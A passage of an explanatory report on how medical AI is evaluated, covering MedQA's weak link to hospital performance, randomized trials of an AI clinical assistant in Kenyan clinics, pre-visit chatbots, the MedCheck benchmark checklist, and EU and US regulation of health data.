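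MedQA did poorly on all three. It has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and its cases contain far fewer medical details than hospital notes. Alaa and colleagues compared it with matched hospital notes to test whether its scores predict clinical performance.

The last column of the table below is not in their paper, but it follows from the other three. If *p* is a model's exam score, *α* its accuracy on cases whose exam question it got right and *β* its accuracy on the rest, then:

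accuracy on all cases = *p* × *α* + (1 − *p*) × *β*

| Model | MedQA | All hospital cases | Cases whose exam question it got right | Cases whose exam question it missed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
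| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues compare the third and fourth columns, find little difference and conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict success on similar cases. That comparison understates the exam's value because the third column includes the cases in the fourth. It is fairer to compare the last two columns, where four of the seven models were more than twice as accurate on cases whose exam question they had got right as on cases whose question they had got wrong. Either the exam detects which subjects a model knows, or some subjects are easy in any form.

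The exam was much worse at ranking the models. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA and first on the hospital cases. The two sets of scores have a correlation of about −0.06, which is practically zero, although with only seven models the true figure could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The hospital test also has a weakness, because it counts the doctor's decision as correct when another drug might have been equally good.

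They suggest that hospitals could run public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well each one predicts performance, without releasing any patient data. This would be better than choosing benchmarks by habit. But it wouldn't have revealed the problem in the Oxford trial, because a clinician has already questioned the patient and written down the important facts by the time a hospital note exists.

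### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for advice and red for a serious concern. Officers have to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

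*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the assistant to a random half of the officers in each clinic. The study reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, so the reported total is probably a typo. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the assistant, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

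The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions and cover the main study period, which began in March.

| Type of error | Visits without the assistant | Visits with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are worthwhile reductions, though the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the assistant. The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult encourages officers to write more. By the end of the study, their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues', so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether there was an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

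The assistant helped much less in its first month, when treatment errors were only 4% lower with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the system faster, refined its instructions, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark scores couldn't have predicted the improvement.

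Patients in the assistant group didn't clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Patients' behavior can also be a misleading measure of care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they were satisfied to have received something.

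### The randomized trial in the same clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the assistant more rigorously in a separate trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

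Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the assistant group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result is good evidence of benefit or harm. The raw failure rate was higher with the assistant but the adjusted odds were lower, perhaps because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the assistant group and only 401 to the other.

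The assistant improved the officers' records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used it. They also judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. But officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve.

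The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Detecting a small difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits the assistant with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Finding it early could greatly help the child without changing the 14-day result.

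GPT-4o's strong benchmark scores were a fair guide to the quality of its advice in Kenya, but not to how often officers would follow it or whether patients would recover. In the Oxford trial, the same model had given the public no measurable help. Its users in Kenya knew which facts to record and could judge its suggestions. They also didn't have to think of a question, because the assistant reviewed their notes automatically.

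### Chatbots that question patients before a visit

Two studies from 2026 tested chatbots that interview patients and pass the results to a doctor. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who went straight to a specialist. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

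PreA saved time only for doctors, because patients first spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Doctors rated its referral reports more than twice as highly as the usual ones, but the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex. None of the main outcomes measured patients' health.

Before the trial, the team compared PreA, which patients and hospital staff had helped design, with a version also fine-tuned on local medical conversations. The version without this fine-tuning did better in simulated tests. Tao and colleagues had worried that real conversations from overstretched clinics would teach the model the shortcuts taken there. Data can therefore closely resemble clinical work and still be poor training material.

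In the other study, 100 patients at a Boston clinic used AMIE, Google's medical interviewing system, before an urgent-care appointment. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that *The Lancet* later published the study with 98 patients.

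AMIE is designed to avoid some of the problems in the Oxford trial. It asks about missing facts, summarizes what it has understood so that the patient can correct it, and leaves the decision to a doctor. But the study had no control group. Clinic staff had also already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognizes most emergencies. The doctors saw AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats, and that Google's parent company funded the work.

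Earlier tests with actors had found AMIE comparable to primary care doctors and in some respects better. In the clinic study, raters who didn't know the source found AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the doctors', but they judged the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

### What better questions can't measure

MedQA's wrong answer keys and missing figures can't explain why its scores fail to predict how well models work in use. The Oxford trial used new scenarios that no model had trained on, and the doctors who wrote them agreed on the right level of care. The scenarios described everyday symptoms and included irrelevant details. Users usually failed to name a relevant condition, even though the models named one almost every time.

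A rough calculation shows why a higher score would have changed little. If people rarely thought of the right condition without the model's help, then:

people who name a relevant condition ≈ conversations that mention one × people who then keep it

0.345 ≈ 0.69 × 0.50

A test that gives the model the whole scenario does not measure either of the numbers on the right. The models already scored 95% on that test, so they could have improved by at most five percentage points.

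Clinicians who curate a dataset can correct wrong answers, add missing information and replace exam questions with patients' own messages. They can also reward a model for asking about missing facts, as some HealthBench criteria do. But a fixed dataset can't record whether a patient would answer the model's question, understand its reply or act on it. Only a study with the people who will use the system can measure that. Such a study still needs careful curation. Bean and colleagues, for example, needed doctors' answers to score their participants.

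Testing with users can be cheap. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, not counting the cost of the researchers' and doctors' time. The doctors' answers in K-QA cost several times as much. A company that sells a health chatbot to the public can afford to repeat the Oxford trial with each major version, and a clinic can reasonably ask to see the results before recommending the chatbot to patients.

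## Checklists, standards and law: how the quality of a health dataset is assessed

Few datasets come with a study of real users like the Oxford trial, so researchers and buyers usually have to judge a dataset from its documentation. Checklists help, mainly by revealing what a dataset's creators failed to do. But nobody has shown that data with a high checklist score lead to safer systems, and the European Union's main rules on data quality won't apply to medical AI until December 2027 at the earliest.

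### How MedCheck scores a benchmark

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks. The criteria cover five phases of a benchmark's life: design (12 criteria), data (11), technical tools (8), evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure (6), and documentation and upkeep (9). A benchmark scores 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, for a maximum of 92.

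The team found 482 candidate publications from 2018 to mid-2025 and kept 56 benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA, MedCalc-Bench and HealthBench. A version of GPT-4o with web search first generated scores for each benchmark, with explanations. Three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then checked those scores against public papers, code and websites, and changed them where they disagreed. A benchmark got 0 on any criterion for which they found no information.

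Chen and colleagues print the full scoring of one benchmark without naming it. It is almost certainly MedQA, because it has 61,097 exam questions and its total of 51 out of 92 points matches the 0.55 they list for MedQA elsewhere. The table shows its scores on the eleven data criteria. The last column is a stricter scoring under the same rules, based on Jin and colleagues' account of how they built MedQA.

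| Data criterion | What earns 2 points | MedCheck's score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable source | A named source, with details such as dates and platforms | 2 | 2 |
| Reliable source | An explanation of why the creators chose the source and why it is reliable | 2 | 1 |
| Real or synthetic | A clear origin, with checks on any synthetic data | 2 | 2 |
| Representative | Figures on key features, compared with the target population | 2 | 0 |
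| Diverse | Coverage of more diseases and departments than the average benchmark | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaned | A description of every cleaning step | 1 | 1 |
| Private | No sensitive data, or lawful protection of it | 2 | 2 |
| Consistent format | Clear, uniform items | 2 | 2 |
| Expert review | A detailed review process that includes medical experts | 2 | 1 |
| Reference answers | An explanation of how the creators wrote and verified them | 2 | 1 |
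| Contamination | Practical steps to prevent or detect it | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 17 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

The English part of MedQA came from three exam-preparation websites and includes mock questions, but the dataset got full marks for a reliable source because its questions supposedly come from official licensing exams. It also got full marks for being representative because Jin and colleagues reported the length and type of the questions, although these don't describe the patients in them.

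MedCheck's score for expert review is just as generous, because the two doctors assessed the textbooks rather than the questions. MedCheck also gave MedQA full marks for its reference answers because they came from exams, although its own rule requires an explanation of how they were verified. Google's physicians later rejected some of those answers.

These differences are large enough to change how MedQA compares with other benchmarks. The average benchmark earned 16.4 of the 22 data points, so a score of 17 puts MedQA slightly above average and a score of 12 puts it well below.

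### What the 56 benchmarks lacked

Chen and colleagues report that 49 of the 56 benchmarks (88%) don't address contamination, 37 (66%) aren't diverse or representative enough, and 31 (55%) have no clear audit or expert review. They call this a crisis. Yet the data phase had the highest average score of the five phases, at 74.7%. Both findings can hold because the total gives a tidy format the same weight as correct answers. A benchmark full of wrong answers would lose only 2 of its 22 points on the criterion for reference answers.

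The contamination figure is the least certain of the three. An appendix to the same paper divides the benchmarks differently: 45% didn't mention contamination, 48% looked for it but didn't deal with it, and 7% looked for it and dealt with it. That would leave 93% without a full response. Some other percentages in the appendix appear to be based on 53 benchmarks, perhaps because the team didn't update them after adding more. In either version, most creators did too little about contamination.

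A benchmark can get full marks on contamination even if its test questions have appeared in training data. Its creators can earn those marks by encrypting the questions, checking for overlap with public training data, or adding a "canary string", an unusual piece of text that lets developers find and remove the file before training. A canary string works only if developers look for it, and it wouldn't have protected MedQA, because the websites its questions came from wouldn't have contained the string.

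The diversity criterion has a different problem. It adds up the types of disease and the medical departments that a benchmark covers, and divides by the number on two standard lists:

coverage = (disease types covered + departments covered) / (all disease types + all departments)

To get full marks, a benchmark must have more than the average coverage, which was 21.8%. A very good benchmark for a heart clinic would therefore lose a point for leaving out skin disease. As new benchmarks raise the average, an old one could also lose a point even if its contents stay the same.

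Even so, the list of gaps is useful to anyone building a benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest adding cases that can't be answered from the patient's record and rewarding a model for replying that it has too little information. These changes would have improved the original MedCalc-Bench, which expected an answer even when a value was missing.

### Reasons to doubt the scores

MedCheck scores what creators have published about their work, so it measures documentation better than it measures the data. A team that checked every answer but didn't write about it gets 0, while a team that describes a weak check in detail may get 2. This rule is reasonable for a buyer, who can't rely on unpublished work.

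The paper calls its scorers domain experts, but it describes them as language-processing researchers and doesn't name any clinician among them. They are well qualified to judge whether a benchmark has a license or working code, but less qualified to judge whether two doctors' review of some textbooks is an adequate check of a medical exam.

The scorers also saw the language model's scores and reasons before they decided. Chen and colleagues argue, plausibly, that this helped them find evidence they might have missed in long documents. But it may also have swayed their judgment, as the answer key may have done in the MedQA audit. It would have been fairer for the researchers to score some benchmarks without the model's help and compare the results.

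All three researchers first scored the same five benchmarks independently and agreed well (kappa of 0.78). They then divided the 56 benchmarks among themselves, so most scores depend on one person's judgment, although the group discussed uncertain cases every week. People with similar training can also agree on a score that is too generous. Members of the team had helped create at least two of the benchmarks, MedChain and Asclepius. The scorers were told to ignore authorship, but outside scorers would have been a better safeguard.

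### Whether a higher score means a better benchmark

Chen and colleagues tried to show that MedCheck scores are related to safety. For each of three benchmarks, they calculated how closely the scores of three OpenAI models matched their scores on MedSafetyBench, a test of medical safety.

| Benchmark | MedCheck score | GPT-4 | o3 | Correlation with safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.75 | 15.0% | 59.9% | +0.70 |
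| CMExam | 0.62 | 25.7% | 57.9% | +0.65 |
| PubMedQA | 0.31 | 75.2% | 16.0% | −0.65 |

Across three benchmarks, MedCheck scores had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each benchmark matched safety, and the lowest-scoring benchmark had the worst match. Three benchmarks would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if the two measures were unrelated. The p-value was 0.156, so the result could easily be due to chance.

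The PubMedQA result is also suspicious. Its questions have three possible answers (yes, no or maybe), so guessing would score about 33%. o3 is a much stronger model than GPT-4 but scored 16%, more likely because it answered in the wrong format or the scoring program misread its answers than because it had less medical knowledge. If so, the negative correlation comes from an error in the experiment, and the apparent link with safety largely disappears.

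This test has an even more basic limitation for judging data quality, because its MedCheck scores average three phases (design, technical tools and evidence of validity) and exclude the eleven data criteria.

A second test used total scores and compared three benchmarks with 100 published cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenge. The correlations were 0.995 for BRIDGE, 0.946 for MedQA and 0.932 for COGNET-MD, in the same order as their MedCheck scores. But each correlation uses only three models, and those models ranked in the same order on every benchmark as on the JAMA cases, apart from a tie on BRIDGE. The small differences between the correlations therefore depend on how far apart the models' scores were. Published cases are also closer to exam questions than to clinical practice.

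Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the safety test is exploratory and that three benchmarks are too few. A study would need about 30 benchmarks to have a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5. For each benchmark, researchers would need to compare models' scores with how those models perform on hospital records or with patients, as Alaa and colleagues did for MedQA alone. Only one of the 56 benchmarks came with any such evidence from its creators.

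### Four instruments with other purposes

MedCheck is for judging a finished benchmark. Other instruments deal with how creators describe a dataset, which patients it covers, or how researchers report a study.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains, suitable uses, upkeep | The dataset's creators |
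| METRIC | 15 aspects of data quality for medical AI | Developers, or anyone assessing their data |
| STANDING Together | Which groups of patients are present, missing or at risk of harm | Creators and users of health datasets |
| TRIPOD-LLM | What a study of a language model should report | Researchers, journal editors and reviewers |

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) takes its idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its properties. A datasheet is an unscored list of questions that a dataset's creators answer in their own words, including whether the people in the data gave consent. Its weakness is that creators can leave parts of it blank, as happened with the similar form on MedDialog's Hugging Face page.

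Schwabe and colleagues published METRIC in 2024, basing it on a systematic review of research on data quality. It sorts 15 aspects of data quality into five groups: the measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. Timeliness would be a useful check on the collection behind *MIRIAD*, since nearly all of its source text dates from before 2022. METRIC doesn't set a pass mark, because the quality a dataset needs depends on its use. A set of questions written ten years ago may be fine for anatomy but is too old for cancer drugs.

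STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations that an international group published in late 2024. Eighteen concern documentation, such as recording patients' ages and ethnic groups and explaining who is missing. The other 11 are for people who use the data and include checking whether a system works worse for some groups. MedDialog, which gives no figures on its patients, would do badly on the documentation recommendations. The recommendations are harder to apply to exam questions because the patients in them are invented.

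TRIPOD-LLM, from Gallifant and colleagues in 2025, is the first reporting guideline written for studies of language models. It has 19 main items, and which of them apply depends on the type of study. TRIPOD-LLM covers the study itself, and Chen and colleagues describe MedCheck as a complement that covers the benchmark the study used. Researchers could follow TRIPOD-LLM perfectly and still have a poor study, for example if they reported that nobody had checked their answer key.

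No published study appears to show that following any of the four makes systems safer. There is some evidence that checklists can help catch very bad data. Gibson and colleagues used the related TRIPOD+AI to document the missing origins of the two Kaggle tables. It is much less clear that checklists can help distinguish a good dataset from a slightly better one. Datasheets and reporting guidelines are still useful because outsiders can't find errors in a process that nobody has described.

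### Whether earlier systems met clinicians' needs

A checklist can also cover a whole question-answering system, including the sources it searches. Kell, Roberts and colleagues, the team behind RealMedQA, used one in *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, a systematic review of 79 studies published before February 2023. They judged each system on whether its answers came from reliable sources, gave practical guidance, suited the clinician's setting and included a rationale, and on whether it resolved conflicting evidence and communicated uncertainty.

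Only 8 of the 79 studies fully met any of these criteria. Five systems used fully reliable sources, two gave an adequate rationale and one resolved conflicting evidence. According to the results section, one system communicated uncertainty, but according to the abstract, none did.

Most systems took their answers from PubMed and gave everything in it the same weight, whether it was a letter to the editor or a major guideline. Two studies found that ranking articles by strength of evidence improved accuracy, and another found that limiting the search to trustworthy websites made answers more relevant. These results conflict with the newer experiments, in which restricting models to medical references didn't help. The older systems mostly returned the passages they found, so better sources changed the answer directly, whereas today's models can fail to use a passage or use it incorrectly.

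The test questions were also unrealistic. Only five studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations, and many others used BioASQ, which includes questions such as which disease is most commonly caused by faulty cilia. Kell and colleagues rated 85% of the systems at high risk of bias, mainly because of the questions. Users evaluated the systems in only seven studies.

Two assessors judged each study in the review, a more careful process than MedCheck's scoring. But Kell and colleagues devised the six criteria themselves and adapted their test for bias from a tool for prediction models. They also searched too early to include studies of today's chatbots. Many current products cite their sources, so they would probably do better on rationale. The review's advice to be cautious about any system that advertises only its accuracy is still sound.

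### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require

Checklists are voluntary, but companies that sell high-risk AI in the European Union will have legal duties. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned uses to those with little or no risk. Article 10 covers the data used for high-risk systems.

Under Article 10, a company must document where its data came from, how it labeled and cleaned them, and what assumptions it made. It must look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps in the data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose.

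The Kaggle stroke table would almost certainly fail Article 10, because nobody can document its origin. A company that tested its product on MedQA would have to explain why it relied on answer keys that physicians had rejected, but the creators of a public benchmark have no obligation to correct it. Article 10 doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable, so a company and a regulator could interpret "to the best extent possible" very differently.

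These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities among the reasons. The new dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable that was last updated in October 2026:

- The rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list of high-risk systems, which includes triage of emergency patients.
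- They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Most software that advises on diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under EU law and needs an outside assessment, so the later date will usually apply. Until then, device law still requires clinical evidence but has no equally detailed rules on training data.

Companies also lack a standard for how to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for one set of standards, and then its August 2025 deadline. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. By October 2026, the only such standard was on quality management, and the others were still in development. For now, each company has to decide for itself what makes a set of patients' questions "sufficiently representative".

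### The dispute over medical devices

Manufacturers wanted medical AI to be regulated only under device law. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents them, argued against parallel duties under two laws and complained that industrial AI had received an exemption while medical devices had not. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* concludes that the May 2026 political agreement settled the question, because devices stay under the high-risk rules.

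This may change. The July regulation lets the Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act. Most of the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 10, don't apply directly to products in that part. A committee of the European Parliament has approved a revised version that keeps most of the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

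The manufacturers have a fair point about duplicate paperwork, especially for small companies. But merging the two sets of rules would protect patients equally well only if the duties on data moved into device law too. Otherwise, a company could show good results in a clinical study without having to explain where its training data came from.

### A quality label for European health data

The European Health Data Space, an EU law from 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use health records held by hospitals, registries and others. It also creates a quality label for the datasets on offer. The label covers a dataset's documentation, technical quality, quality checks, patient coverage, and access conditions. It is compulsory for datasets that received public funding and voluntary for the rest. Most of the rules on this access start in March 2029.

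A label of this sort would have exposed the Kaggle tables at once, because the holder must state the source of the data. It will be less useful for finding errors inside a record, because a hospital's notes can be complete, consistent and recent and still contain a wrong diagnosis. The label also won't help with most datasets used to test medical chatbots, because exam questions and forum posts copied from websites aren't health records that a hospital shares under this law.

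### What US regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that is a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies keep test data independent of training data and describe how they collected the data, how they established the reference answers and whether the data represent the intended patients. MedQA's random split would be weak evidence of independence. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it can expect questions when it applies to sell a device.

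Some medical software never reaches that stage, because a 2016 law exempts certain software for health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A product that answers a doctor's question and shows its sources may qualify. The exemption assumes that the doctor will check those sources and that checking them will reveal a mistake. A doctor would have had to read the study itself to catch GPT-4o's misleading citation on ibuprofen doses.

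### Where general chatbots fall outside the rules

Whether a product counts as a medical device under European or American law depends heavily on the purpose that the company gives it. A general-use chatbot that the company doesn't present as a tool for diagnosis or treatment is usually not a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. A disclaimer isn't always enough to avoid the rules, because regulators also consider how the company advertises the product.

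Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general models to publish a summary of their training content and to give companies that build on a model information about the type and origin of its data. This information is useful to a company that wants to turn a general model into a medical device, since it can't inspect the training data itself. But a summary of trillions of words can't list every page, so two blog posts about bixonimania wouldn't appear in it. These rules also don't require anyone to check whether the medical text is correct.

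The woman on lisinopril and a diuretic could therefore get advice under very different rules, depending on the product. Neither Article 10 nor the FDA's guidance on device data will apply if her son asks a general chatbot about ibuprofen. But a product her clinic buys to advise on each patient's medicines is probably a medical device in Europe, even if it runs on the same model.
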